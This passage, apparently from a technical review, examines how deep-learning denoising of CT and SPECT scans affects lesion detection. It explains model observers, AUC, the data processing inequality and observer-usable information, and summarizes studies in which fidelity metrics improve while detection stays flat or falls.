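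Barrett and colleagues cite good evidence for the channelized Hotelling observer (CHO). It correctly predicted the lowest contrast people could detect across radiation doses spanning several powers of ten. In a CT phantom study, a CHO with 60 channels performed in close correlation with human readers for a classical and an iterative reconstruction. The CHO is also practical on a large scale. *Task-based quantification of image quality using a model observer in abdominal CT* (Racine, Ryckx and colleagues, 2018) used it to compare 68 CT systems at 62 centers.

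The main limitation of a standard CHO is that it must be given the lesion's possible location, whereas a radiologist usually has to search. If the lesion could be anywhere, the average difference image is so spread out that the weights are nearly uniform. A standard CHO also does not account for a false lesion that a network adds elsewhere in the image, so it can miss many of the hallucinations described earlier. Newer visual search models first identify suspicious locations.

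### From contrast and noise to AUC

The CHO formula is easier to interpret after a change of axes. The eigenvectors $\mathbf{u}_m$ of $\mathbf{K}_v$ are combinations of channels that vary independently of each other in the sense of having no correlation, and the eigenvalue $\lambda_m$ is the variance of each combination. If $\alpha_m = \mathbf{u}_m^T\Delta\bar{\mathbf{v}}$ is the amount of lesion contrast in that combination, then

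$$\text{SNR}^2 = \sum_m \frac{\alpha_m^2}{\lambda_m}$$

For the two patches, the combinations are their sum and their difference, scaled to unit length. Each has an $\alpha^2$ of 0.5, but the variance is 1.6 for the sum and 0.4 for the difference. The total is 0.5/1.6 + 0.5/0.4 = 1.56, which is 1.25 squared, as before. Most of the total comes from the difference, because the difference varies less between patients.

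If the observer's scores follow a normal distribution in each group, the SNR determines the AUC:

$$\text{AUC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{\text{SNR}}{2}\right)$$

The error function, erf, rises from 0 to 1 as its argument grows from zero. An SNR of 0 gives an AUC of 0.5, an SNR of 1 gives 0.76 and an SNR of 2 gives 0.92.

Yu and colleagues print both formulas differently, with $\lambda_m^2$ in the sum and erf(SNR) in the AUC, but both differences look like misprints. Their expression for $\mathbf{K}_v^{-1}$ leads to $\lambda_m$, and using $\lambda_m^2$ would give 3.32 instead of 1.56 for the two patches. Barrett and colleagues and *Comparison of Lesion Detection and Quantification in MAP Reconstruction* both have SNR/2 instead of SNR in the AUC formula. The differences don't affect the AUCs that Yu and colleagues report, because those were estimated from fitted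 ROC curves.

These formulas show how denoising can reduce the error and still make a lesion harder to detect. Suppose a lesion has a contrast of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. A network halves the contrast and reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.6.

| Image | Contrast | Noise | SNR | AUC | Mean squared error at the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before denoising | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 1 |
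| After denoising | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.61 |

The error after denoising has two parts, 0.25 from the missing half of the contrast and 0.36 from the remaining noise. Healthy patients have no contrast to lose, so the error at the same spot falls from 1 to 0.36. The denoised image would therefore score better on a fidelity metric in both groups, although an observer looking at that spot now does worse.

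Halving the brightness of the spot in every image could not cause this, because the noise would fall to 0.5 along with the contrast and the SNR would stay at 1. For the noise to be 0.6, the network must mix in variation from elsewhere, with a variance of 0.11. It would do so if it added half the brightness of the spot to a third of the brightness of an unrelated neighbor that contains no lesion. Smoothing similarly mixes the brightness of a spot with that of its neighbors.

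### Studies with human readers

The most direct test uses radiologists. In a typical study, several radiologists read the same patients' images from each reconstruction method and rate how suspicious each image looks. They read the images in random order, often with weeks between sessions so that they don't remember the cases. The analysis has to allow for differences between readers as well as between patients, or the result may apply only to the radiologists who took part.

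Such studies take a lot of readers' time. If five radiologists each read images of 200 patients reconstructed by four methods, they make 4,000 readings, which takes 133 hours at two minutes each. Researchers also have to establish the correct diagnosis for every patient. The conditions are also artificial, because diseased cases are usually more common than in a clinic and no patient's treatment depends on the answer. A new version of the software may require another study.

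A forced-choice test is quicker. The reader sees two images, one with a lesion and one without, and picks the one with the lesion. The share of correct choices equals the AUC (Myers, 2016, *Image Quality*). But a radiologist at work never knows in advance that exactly one of two patients has the disease.

In interchangeability studies, researchers measure how often two readers disagree when both use the standard image and when one uses the new image instead. If the new image adds less disagreement than a limit chosen in advance, they treat the images as interchangeable. Because these studies do not need an independent diagnosis, they can include ordinary patients, most of whom will never have a biopsy or another definitive test. Each patient's images must still be read several times.

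The weakness of this design is that it measures agreement rather than accuracy. Readers may agree on a wrong diagnosis, and a new image could fail the test because it reveals more disease than the standard one. Rare findings also have little influence on the result. Suppose 2% of patients have a small lesion that the new image always hides. Disagreement about that lesion can rise by at most 2 percentage points across all patients, so the image would pass if the limit were 5 points. Averaging can therefore hide the loss of small lesions, much as it does in PSNR, unless the researchers recruit enough patients who have them and analyze those patients separately.

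### Virtual clinical trials

A virtual clinical trial replaces every part of a reader study with software. The patients are digital phantoms, computer models of the body that vary in size, anatomy and tracer uptake. A simulation tracks photons through the body and scanner, and a reconstruction program turns the simulated measurements into images. A model observer then makes the diagnosis. Yu and colleagues generated 4,800 such patients to test a network that denoises heart scans.

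In a simulation, researchers know the correct answer exactly because they put the disease in the virtual patient, and no one receives any radiation. They can scan the same patient at five different doses, or with and without a lesion, which is impossible in a hospital. Once the software has been built and validated, which takes work, adding more patients is easy.

The results depend on how realistic each part of the trial is. Yu and colleagues point out that real images may contain features that help a denoising network and that simulated images lack. Real images may also be harder for the network, since real patients can have unusual anatomy or several diseases at once. The model observer may not match human readers, either. Other groups had compared this type of CHO with people at about a tenth of the normal count level, but the trial also used it at a twentieth. Even if the observer matches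 human readers on conventional images, it may not match them on a network's output, which has a different texture. Yu and colleagues recommend virtual trials for choosing which methods deserve a clinical study.

Researchers can also insert artificial disease into real scans. *CTLESS* (Yu, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) did this to test a network that corrects heart scans for the radiation absorbed by the body, a correction that normally requires an extra CT scan. The researchers inserted 27 kinds of defect into scans of 131 patients with normal hearts and left those of another 135 unchanged. Their target was to show that the network's AUC was no more than 5% below that of the CT-based correction. A pilot study had indicated that 129 patients per group would give an 80% chance of showing this if the methods were equally good. The network met the target. The anatomy and noise were real, but the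 test used a CHO instead of doctors, and the defects were simpler than some real ones.

### Observer-usable information

AUC has two drawbacks that a recent measure is meant to address. It applies naturally only to two groups, and it stops changing once the observer ranks nearly every case correctly. Lu, Sengupta and colleagues (2025), in *Observer-usable Information as a Task-specific Image Quality Metric*, propose measuring how much an image reduces an observer's uncertainty about the diagnosis:

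$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X\to Y) = H(Y) - \min_{v\in\mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 v(Y\mid X)\big]$$

$H(Y)$ is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, which is 1 bit if half the patients have the disease. $\mathcal{V}$ is a family of observers, such as the classifiers that a neural network of a given size can represent. Each observer $v$ looks at an image $X$ and assigns a probability to the correct diagnosis $Y$. The second term is the average uncertainty that remains for the best observer in the family. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible observer, the measure describes the ideal observer. With a smaller family, processing the image can raise the score by making the information easier for those observers to use.

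Suppose one observer always gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 90% and another always gives it 60%. Both rank every diseased patient above every healthy one, so both have an AUC of 1. The remaining uncertainty is 0.15 bits for the first and 0.74 for the second, leaving 0.85 and 0.26 bits of usable information. The same calculation works for three or more diagnoses.

The drawback of this extra sensitivity is that the second observer could get a better score by expressing more confidence, without using any new information from the image. If the family includes observers that do this, minimizing over the family should find them. In practice, though, the estimate depends on how well the network is trained, so a low score could result from a poor image or a poorly trained observer.

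Lu and colleagues tested the measure on 11,130 brain MRI slices from healthy adults. They inserted artificial spots into some slices, simulated the coarse, noisy images of a low-field scanner, and trained a network to restore them. In one setting, restoration raised PSNR from 15.7 to 30.0 dB. It helped small classifiers find the spots, but large classifiers did better with the unrestored images. Both AUC and usable information showed this pattern, and the two were almost perfectly correlated across the two-group experiments.

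Usable information kept rising as the classifiers got larger, even after AUC leveled off, which Lu and colleagues interpret as greater sensitivity. But they calculated usable information on the training images and AUC on separate test images. Some of the rise could therefore be overfitting, since a larger network can fit its training images better without classifying new ones any better. They also did not compare usable information with human readers, so for now it is better supported as an addition to AUC than as a replacement.

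### What the guidelines and the FDA ask for

In nuclear medicine, researchers have explicit advice on which kind of evidence supports which claim. The RELAINCE guidelines, which a task force of the Society of Nuclear Medicine and Molecular Imaging published in *Nuclear Medicine and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), divide evaluation into four classes:

- promise
- technical performance on a specific task
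- effect on clinical decisions
- performance after deployment

Each evaluation should lead to a claim that fits its class. A better PSNR might support a claim of promise. A virtual trial with a model observer belongs in the second class, and showing that doctors make better decisions requires a study in the third. The CTLESS evaluation followed these guidelines, and although the method succeeded, Yu and colleagues concluded only that it merits further clinical evaluation.

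The FDA's *Catalog of Regulatory Science Tools to Help Assess New Medical Devices* includes a task-based test for CT reconstruction and denoising software, including deep-learning products. A developer scans a standard phantom containing faint targets at known positions, and a channelized Hotelling observer tries to detect them. According to the FDA's *Low Contrast Detectability for CT (LCD-CT) Toolbox*, the test software calculates AUC and a detectability SNR, and developers can use it for an initial evaluation of image quality or dose reduction. A similar FDA tool for three-dimensional breast X-rays uses a neural network as the observer.

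The FDA doesn't require a particular model observer. According to *CT metal artifact reduction algorithms* (2020), manufacturers may choose the model and its channels, but human performance should guide the choice.

The CT test makes products easy to compare, but its plain phantom leaves out anatomy. Barrett and colleagues advise against testing on a completely known background because it can lead to wrong conclusions about dose. Suppose a lesion has a contrast of 1, and noise and anatomy each contribute 0.5 to the variance. Doubling the dose halves the noise variance, so SNR² rises from 1 to 1.33. Without anatomy, it would rise from 2 to 4. A plain phantom also gives a network few opportunities to add false structure resembling what it learned from patients.

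A CT reconstruction or denoising network developed for adults may not work as well in children. FDA scientists studied how to test these products for use in children in *Pediatric-Specific Evaluations for Deep Learning CT Image Reconstruction and Denoising Techniques* (Nelson, Kc and colleagues, 2023). An FDA poster describes a toolkit with child-sized phantoms and a group of virtual child patients.

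The CHO is now in dispute. In 2025 the campaign group Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility (PEER) filed a complaint on behalf of itself and an FDA scientist. PEER's *Information Quality Act Demand for Correction* (2025) calls the CHO "unfalsifiable and unreliable", and the group wants the FDA to remove the CT tool from its catalog. PEER requested reconsideration in 2026. Developers choose the CHO's channels and internal noise, so they could tune both until the model agrees with human readers. But Barrett and colleagues report that the exact shape of the channels made little difference as long as they did not respond to overall brightness, and that a version with internal noise needed no adjustable parameters. That evidence is from before neural-network reconstruction became common, so new comparisons with radiologists would do more to settle the dispute than the older ones.

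Manufacturers' own evidence usually consists only of laboratory tests and overall ratings of image quality. *Deep Learning Image Reconstruction*, by the medical-device consultancy Innolitics, summarizes the evidence for one CT product as laboratory testing without clinical data. The tests covered low-contrast detectability as well as noise, resolution and artifacts. For another product, it lists phantom tests and two small image-rating studies. In the larger study, two radiologists rated 80 cases on a four-point scale and found the diagnostic quality equal to or better than that of filtered back projection.

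Such ratings don't measure how often radiologists miss lesions, and 80 cases would be too few to rule out occasional misses anyway. Even if all 80 patients had a small lesion and the radiologists found every one, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate would be 3.7%.

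## Can processing an image make disease easier to find?

Denoising can help some observers find disease, but it cannot help the ideal observer, which already uses all the diagnostic information in the original image. Whether it helps a radiologist depends on how much of that information the radiologist cannot use, and how much of it the denoiser removes.

### Why denoising cannot help an ideal observer

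The reason is a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let $Y$ be the diagnosis, $X$ the original image and $Z$ the denoised image. If a program computes $Z$ from $X$ alone, then

$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X)$$

where the mutual information $I$ is the number of bits by which knowing the image reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis.

Anyone who has the original image can run the denoiser and then apply the best decision rule for denoised images, so the best rule for original images must do at least as well. This informal argument also holds for AUC and the error rate.

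The formal proof in *On the Upper Limit of Separability* (2017) takes the information in both images together and splits it in two ways:

$$I(Y;X,Z) = I(Y;X) + I(Y;Z\mid X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z)$$

Someone who knows $X$ learns nothing more about the diagnosis from $Z$, so $I(Y;Z\mid X)$ is zero. This leaves

$$I(Y;X) = I(Y;Z) + I(Y;X\mid Z)$$

The last term is the information that the processing destroyed. It cannot be negative, which proves the inequality.

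Processing destroys information when it turns different images into the same image. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and a scanner can produce only three images. Image A appears in 30% of diseased patients and 10% of healthy ones, image B in 10% and 30%, and image C in the remaining 60% of each group. The best rule calls A diseased, calls B healthy and guesses at C, so it is wrong for 40% of patients. If a denoiser turns A and B into the same image, that image appears in 40% of each group, and the best rule is wrong for 50% of patients. Merging two images that were equally strong evidence of disease would not have increased the error rate.

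A reversible step, such as turning an image into its negative, never turns two different images into the same one, so it loses no information and leaves an ideal observer's score unchanged. *Likelihood ratio for a binary Bayesian classifier under a noise-exclusion model* (2026) lists this insensitivity as a limitation of ideal observers, because developers want to evaluate some kinds of filtering and reconstruction that don't affect the scores.

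The inequality assumes that the program has no other information about the patient, so a program that also used an earlier scan or a blood test could add information. Training a denoiser on other patients' scans adds none for the ideal observer, which by definition already uses the statistics that the denoiser learns from those scans.

### Why other observers can gain

An encrypted message contains the same information as the original text, but only someone who can decrypt it can use that information. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) gives decryption as an example of how computation can create usable information for an observer with limited abilities. Lu and colleagues later applied the paper's measure of usable information to medical images.

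A classifier trained on a limited number of examples is also less than ideal. In *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, Turgeman and Tirer (2025) proved that for any finite training set, some form of processing lowers such a classifier's error rate.

Their proof concerns two equally common classes. Each example is a list of $d$ numbers, which vary around the mean of its class with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The classifier averages $N$ training examples from each class and assigns a new example to the class with the nearer average. With unlimited training data, it would be ideal. Its error rate is approximately

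$$p = Q\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{S}}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{N}\left(1+\frac{d}{2S}\right) + \frac{d}{4SN^2}}}\right)$$

Here $Q(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$, and $S$ measures the separation between the two classes, whose means are $2\sigma\sqrt{S}$ apart. The approximation improves as $d$ grows.

The processing reduces each example from $d$ numbers to $k$ while preserving the distance between the means. The same formula, with $k$ in place of $d$, then gives the new error rate. Since $d$ appears only in the denominator, a smaller value always gives a lower error.

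If $S = 4$, $N = 10$ and each example has 1,000 numbers, the expression under the square root in the denominator is 1 + 12.6 + 0.6 = 14.2, so the error is $Q(2/3.77)$, or 30%. With 100 numbers per example, the expression is 2.4 and the error is $Q(2/1.55)$, or 10%. An ideal classifier would have an error of $Q(2)$, or 2.3%.

| Training examples per class | Error with 1,000 numbers | Error with 100 numbers |
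|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 10% |
| 100 | 9.2% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Unlimited | 2.3% | 2.3% |

The improvement comes from better estimates of the means. Averaging $N$ examples leaves a squared error of $\sigma^2 d/N$ in each estimated mean. With 1,000 numbers and ten examples, the estimate is typically off by 10σ, although the true means are only 4σ apart. With 100 numbers, it is off by about 3.2σ. The processing removes 900 numbers' worth of irrelevant variation that the classifier had too few examples to average out, but it adds no information about the class.

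The theorem shows that helpful processing exists, but not that a particular denoiser provides it. If a reduction to 100 numbers discarded the difference between the means, the classifier would do no better than chance. Turgeman and Tirer also proved that a program can learn a suitable reduction from unlabeled examples, though it may need many. In simulations with 2,000 numbers per example, reductions learned from 50,000 unlabeled examples followed the predicted trends, and those learned from 5 million came closer to the predicted gains.

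They then tested an ordinary denoiser on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They added noise to the photographs and trained the denoiser on 15,000 of them with squared error. They used the rest to train one classifier on noisy images and another on denoised ones. The table shows the results at the lower of two noise levels.

| Labeled training images | Error on noisy images | Error on denoised images | Relative reduction |
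|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 63.3% | 11% |
| 5,000 | 60.4% | 49.8% | 18% |
| 35,000 | 35.8% | 33.8% | 5% |

At the higher noise level, denoising reduced the error from 65.0% to 56.2% with 5,000 labeled images and from 45.4% to 43.2% with 35,000. The theory predicts that the relative gain peaks at an intermediate number of training images, and that the peak is higher for cleaner data. Both predictions held in the experiments, where the relative gain peaked at 18% at the lower noise level and 14% at the higher one.

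Some of the gain may have come from extra data, since the denoiser was trained on 15,000 images that the classifiers did not use. A denoiser trained without clean reference images gave similar results, but it also used those extra images. A hospital could similarly have many unlabeled scans but few confirmed diagnoses.

Processing can also help a classifier without producing a better-looking picture. In another experiment, a network reduced each noisy photograph to 256 numbers. With 5,000 labeled images in 100 categories, this lowered the classifier's error rate from 80.0% to 48.7%.

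### An early test on simulated nuclear scans

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Impact of Deep Neural Network-based Image Denoising*, had already tested denoising on images closer to medical ones. They simulated noisy nuclear-medicine images of 64 × 64 pixels, with random smooth lumps in place of anatomy. Half the images also contained a small, faint spot at a known position, and the observers had to decide whether it was there.

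The researchers trained two types of denoising network on 20,000 noisy images with noise-free references. One type, a plain convolutional network, was trained with squared error. The other, a residual network with shortcuts between layers, was trained with a perceptual loss. The networks had between 3 and 13 layers. The observers included a large neural-network classifier that approximated the ideal observer, a Hotelling observer and a channelized Hotelling observer (CHO).

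All of these observers detected the spot better in the noisy originals than in the denoised images, although denoising greatly improved the fidelity scores. The plain network lowered RMSE from 75.4 to 13.1 with 3 layers and to 11.5 with 13 layers, and raised SSIM from 0.37 to 0.937 and 0.954, respectively. The near-ideal and Hotelling observers did worse as the denoising networks became deeper, so a developer who chose the depth by RMSE or SSIM would have chosen the network with which these two observers performed worst.

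Performance changed little with depth for both the CHO and a simpler observer that compares the image with the lesion's shape and ignores correlations between pixels. Li and colleagues concluded that denoising had mainly damaged those correlations, which the Hotelling observer relies on.

A version of the Hotelling observer detected the largest spots, with a width parameter of 3 pixels, about as well after denoising as before, whatever the depth of the network. For smaller spots, its performance fell faster as depth increased, probably because they contribute less to the squared error.

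Denoising the images with a three-layer network helped a shallow classifier detect the spot, but the benefit disappeared when either the classifier or the denoiser was deeper.

Lu and colleagues found a similar reversal with restored brain MRI, but not in their second task, in which classifiers had to tell whether an image contained no spots, one or two. In that task, classifiers of every size tested did better with restored images, although the advantage was very small for the largest ones. Restoration could not have helped an ideal observer, so even the largest classifier probably still fell short of ideal performance.

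### Destroyed information and unusable information

An observer can do worse on a denoised image because the denoiser destroyed information or because it left the information in a form that this observer can't use. A better observer would help only in the second case. When an observer does better on a processed image, the result is easier to interpret, because the improvement can only come from making existing information more usable, as *Data Checklist* (2024) explains.

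Li and colleagues interpreted their results as a loss of task-relevant information. This probably explains at least part of the decline, but their experiment on purely linear networks shows how hard it is to be sure. They measured how well an observer could detect a spot from the output of each layer. The AUC was 0.638 for the noisy image and stayed there until the last layer, where it fell to 0.616 in a 15-layer network but did not change in a 3-layer one. The last layer combines 32 sets of features into one image, and they suggested that some useful features lay in that layer's null space.

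However, some of the decline may come from the regularized Hotelling observer used to measure it. This observer leaves out patterns that vary too little for the calculation to be stable, and deeper networks pushed more patterns below this cutoff. Even if a network shrinks a pattern to a thousandth of its size, the lesion's contrast and the noise in that pattern shrink together, so an ordinary Hotelling observer could still use it in exact arithmetic. Similarly, the large classifier only approximated the ideal observer, and the approximation may have been worse on denoised images.

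In the simplest case, a denoiser can fade a lesion without destroying any information about it. Suppose the background is known, and so are the lesion's position, shape and brightness. The only unknown is whether the lesion is present. As in the earlier example of 100 patients, the lesion has a brightness of 10 and is present in 20% of patients, but now each patient has a different noisy reading at the spot. The noise has a standard deviation of 10. The denoiser with the lowest squared error shows 10 times the probability that the lesion is there:

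| Noisy reading | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a lesion | Brightness shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61 | 13% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.65 | 29% | 2.9 |
| 20 | 4.48 | 53% | 5.3 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 75% | 7.5 |

A higher reading always produces a brighter spot after denoising, so the patients stay in the same order and the AUC stays at 0.76. The mean squared error at the spot falls from 100 to less than 16. The lesions look faint, but an observer who lowered the threshold to match would miss no more of them than before.

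When anatomy varies between patients, the brightness of the spot is no longer a reliable guide to how likely a lesion is. Suppose one patient has a 20% probability of a lesion, which adds 2 to the brightness of the spot, and the network estimates the brightness of the normal tissue there as 3. The image shows 5. Another patient has a 40% probability, which adds 4, and an estimated tissue brightness of 0, so the image shows 4. An observer who compares the spots would rank the first patient as more likely to have a lesion, although the second is.

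A denoiser can reduce the noise in an image and still keep all the information the image contained. If the noise is Gaussian, the denoiser with the lowest possible mean squared error gives a different output for every input, according to *Provable Convergence of Plug-and-Play Priors with MMSE denoisers* (2020). Someone who knew this denoiser perfectly could in principle reverse it and recover the noisy image.

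Zhou (2026), in *Score-Based Ideal Observer Approximation via Denoising Score Matching for Signal-Known-Exactly Detection Tasks*, found a practical way to use such a denoiser to approximate the ideal observer. Zhou, who also worked on the 2021 study, estimates the logarithm of the likelihood ratio as

$$\log\Lambda(\mathbf{g}) \approx \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbf{s}^T\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\mathbf{r}\!\left(\mathbf{g}-\tfrac{k}{K}\mathbf{s}\right)\right]$$

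where $\mathbf{g}$ is the noisy image, $\mathbf{s}$ is the known lesion and $\mathbf{r}$ is whatever the network removes as noise. The program subtracts increasing fractions of the lesion from the image and denoises each version. It then averages what the network removed and measures how strongly the average resembles the lesion. Because the network has trained only on images without lesions, it tends to remove a lesion along with the noise, so the removed part contains the evidence.

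Zhou trained the network to minimize squared error on 100,000 simulated backgrounds. Five versions of each test image were enough for the network's ROC curve to closely match that of a much slower approximation of the ideal observer and to be well above the Hotelling observer's. The network can be used for other known lesions without retraining.

A network trained with squared error can therefore learn nearly everything needed for an ideal decision, at least for a known lesion in simple simulated images. But Zhou's method starts from the noisy image and runs the network several times, while a radiologist usually sees one denoised image, without the part that the network removed.

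Real networks only approximate the exact denoiser, so they may also give nearly identical outputs for images that differ in an important way, especially if such differences were rare in training. Storing these outputs with a limited number of gray levels can then make them identical, which destroys the remaining information about the difference.

A radiologist also can't mentally reverse a neural network's processing. Increasing the display contrast makes a faded lesion easier to see, but it also amplifies the remaining background variation. The CHO used by Li and colleagues does not fully represent the difficulty of seeing faint lesions. Its internal noise was proportional to the variation in the image, so if denoising reduced everything by the same factor, the internal noise would shrink too, while a person's visual limits would stay the same. However, less noise might help a person more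 than it helped the CHO, and none of these experiments included human readers.

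## What happened when denoised CT and nuclear scans were tested on finding disease?

In most tests on CT and nuclear scans, denoising improved fidelity scores but did not help observers find more disease than in the same scans before denoising. In one early simulation, it made detection clearly worse. Newer networks tested on patients since 2025 have mostly left detection about the same at a given dose, although readers often prefer the denoised images. These networks have not made up for a large cut in dose when the lesions are small.

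### Heart scans

Yu and colleagues ran a virtual trial of heart scans made with single photon emission computed tomography (SPECT), using 4,800 simulated patients. In a SPECT heart scan, the patient receives a radioactive tracer, which healthy heart muscle takes up from the blood. Muscle with a poor blood supply takes up less and appears as a dim patch, called a perfusion defect.

The researchers divided the patients into four groups of 1,200, assigned a different defect to each group, and gave it to half the patients in that group. Two defects had a contrast of 50% and spanned 120 degrees of the wall of the left ventricle, one at the front of the heart and one on its underside. The other two were in the same places but had a contrast of 25% and spanned 90 degrees. Each patient had simulated scans at the normal dose and at 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of it. Noise limits detection at the lower doses,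 so a good denoiser could have improved it.

Yu and colleagues trained sixteen networks, one for each combination of defect and dose, to turn low-dose images into normal-dose ones. They trained each network on 200 pairs of images by minimizing mean squared error, which they also used to choose the network's size. They then used a CHO to look for the defect in 400 other pairs, in a slice centered where the defect would be.

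RMSE and SSIM improved significantly for every defect at every dose. AUC did not change significantly for any of them, and the ROC curves before and after denoising almost overlapped. Yu and colleagues write in their abstract that denoising often degraded detection. The observer's SNR, which they calculated separately, did fall for every type of defect, but the AUC results support only the conclusion that denoising brought no measurable benefit.

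The SNR calculation also shows why the cleaner images did not help. Denoising reduced the variation in the channel outputs, but it also reduced the average difference between images with and without a defect, and this loss of contrast outweighed the reduction in noise. In some example images at 20% of the normal dose, the network filled in a real defect that was visible before denoising, and in others it created a defect in a healthy heart.

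Yu and colleagues do not conclude that denoising is ineffective in general. They tested one common type of network on simulated patients, with one loss function and a small training set of 200 pairs. However, each network handled only one kind of defect, always in the same part of the heart, which should have made the defect easier to preserve than in a hospital. They suggest that a loss function that accounts for the detection task might work better, and the later network DEMIST uses this idea.

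Three of the same researchers had already examined how the effect of denoising depends on the lesion. Yu, Rahman and Jha (2022), in *Investigating the limited performance of a deep-learning-based SPECT denoising approach*, simulated two-dimensional SPECT scans with a fifth of the normal counts and random lumps in place of anatomy. Half the images had a bright disk at the center, in one of five sizes (10 to 30 millimeters) and one of four brightnesses (1.4 to 2 times the background). A single network, trained on 4,000 pairs of images, denoised images with all 20 kinds of disk and images with none.

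| Images | RMSE | SSIM | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before denoising | 0.056 | 0.40 | 0.81 |
| After denoising | 0.030 | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Denoising did not improve detection for any of the 20 kinds of disk. Among the brightest disks, AUC fell less for the larger ones, which suggests that the network acted like a smoothing filter and removed fine detail.

Lesion size may also explain why detection fell clearly in the 2022 study but hardly changed in the heart trial. A defect spanning 90 degrees of the heart wall is about 4 centimeters long, longer than the widest disk. But the 2022 network's task was also harder, because it had to preserve lesions of many sizes, while each network in the heart trial had to preserve only one.

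Sohlberg, Kangasmaa and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of deep learning-based denoising methods in cardiac SPECT*, inserted artificial defects into the scans of 20 patients with normal hearts and discarded part of the data to simulate shorter scans. Clinical software then scored each scan for defects. With a full-length scan, the AUC averaged 0.97. With a quarter of the scan time, it averaged 0.93, both without denoising and with three denoising networks trained on squared error.

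A fourth network, trained partly with an adversarial loss, produced the least noisy images but had the lowest average AUC of the networks, at 0.91. The difference from the undenoised scans was not significant. SSIM was a better guide to detection than noise level here, because this network also had the lowest SSIM in every comparison.

Aghakhan Olia, Kamali-Asl and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning–based denoising of low-dose SPECT myocardial perfusion images*, asked a nuclear medicine specialist to judge denoised heart scans from 35 patients. The specialist accepted all of them at half the normal dose, 80% at a quarter and 11% at an eighth. Over the same range, the correlation with the normal-dose scans fell only from 0.997 to 0.987. The rejection of most scans at the lowest dose would have been hard to predict from such a small drop in correlation, although one specialist's judgment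 of whether a scan is acceptable does not measure diagnostic accuracy.

### Faint targets in CT

*Assessing the performance of CT image denoisers using Laguerre-Gauss Channelized Hotelling Observer* (Kc and Zeng, 2024), an FDA study, compared eight denoising programs on CT scans at a quarter of the normal dose. Three were conventional filters and five were neural networks trained on scans of six patients. On another patient's scans, six programs raised PSNR by 2.4 to 3.8 dB. The other two, both neural networks, lowered it slightly, and one of these used an adversarial loss.

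The researchers then simulated scans of a phantom containing four faint disks. The smallest was 3 millimeters wide and differed from its surroundings by 14 Hounsfield units (HU), the CT brightness scale on which air is −1,000 and water is 0. The largest was 10 millimeters wide and differed by only 3 HU. A CHO detected the disks less well in denoised quarter-dose images than in normal-dose images.

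The quarter-dose scans contained less information to begin with, so that comparison does not show that denoising did any harm. The AUC was similar for the same quarter-dose images before and after denoising, with some programs raising it a little and others lowering it. An improvement of up to 3.8 dB therefore brought neither a substantial gain nor a consistent loss in detection. The networks were trained on patient images but tested on a phantom with a plain background, so they might perform differently on real anatomy.

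Sereda and Jha (2026), in *One Step Is Optimal*, tested newer training methods on real abdominal scans with small artificial lesions inserted at three contrast levels. They ran 27 tests, combining three network designs, three ways of training and three random starting points. The networks trained on normal-dose references raised PSNR by about 4 dB. The table shows how these networks affected a CHO's performance, with approximate AUCs calculated from the SNRs.

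| Lesion contrast | SNR before denoising | SNR after denoising | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 HU | 1.51 | 1.55 | 0.857 | 0.863 |
| 80 HU | 3.03 | 3.08 | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| 160 HU | 6.06 | 5.66 | over 0.9999 | over 0.9999 |

At 160 HU, the SNR fell in all 27 tests, by an average of 7% to 8%. Sereda and Jha emphasize this result as evidence that detectability can fall while PSNR rises. But the observer detected these high-contrast lesions so easily that the loss made almost no difference to the AUC. The result at 40 HU is more relevant to lesions that someone might miss, and the networks trained on normal-dose references helped slightly at that contrast.

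No denoiser could have helped much in this test, because SNR was only about 2% higher in the normal-dose scans than in the low-dose ones. Sereda and Jha also checked places without a lesion and found no clear increase in false lesion-like signals.

Conventional methods can also lose lesions when developers tune them for fidelity. *Learned Regularization for Sparse-View CT* (2026), which covers scans that record X-rays from relatively few angles, tested total variation, a method that uses no neural network and favors smooth areas with sharp edges. After the researchers tuned it for PSNR, it scored 0.81 to 2.28 dB higher than filtered back projection. But its AUC for detecting inserted lesions was lower in all nine combinations of dose and number of angles, significantly in seven, and by as much as 0.20.

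A method that included a trained denoiser avoided most of this loss but was never significantly better than filtered back projection. With 60 angles at full dose, filtered back projection kept 31% to 67% of a lesion's contrast, while total variation and the learned method kept 7% to 32%. The detection scores of those two methods came mainly from lower noise. The largest, highest-contrast lesions were easy to find with every method at full dose.

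### Radiologists looking for liver lesions

Small liver metastases are hard to detect on CT because they differ little in brightness from the liver around them. Before neural networks, manufacturers used iterative reconstruction, which repeatedly adjusts an image to fit the measurements while suppressing noise. Jensen, Wagner-Bartak and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of Colorectal Hepatic Metastases Is Superior at Standard Radiation Dose CT*, found that even a modest dose reduction impaired radiologists' performance and that iterative reconstruction did not prevent this.

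Jensen, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Reduced-Dose Deep Learning Reconstruction for Abdominal CT of Liver Metastases*, then tested a neural network for reconstructing low-dose CT. They scanned 51 people with colorectal cancer twice in the same breath hold, once at the standard dose and once with 65% less radiation. They reconstructed the standard scan with filtered back projection and the low-dose scan with the network. Three radiologists rated the low-dose images better, and metastases stood out more clearly from the noise (a contrast-to-noise ratio of 3.9 versus 3.5).

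Even so, the radiologists detected only 47 of the 65 lesions measuring 5 millimeters or less, compared with 63 on the standard scan. Detection of larger lesions did not differ. Accuracy across all 161 lesions fell from 80% to 67%, and the radiologists were less confident.

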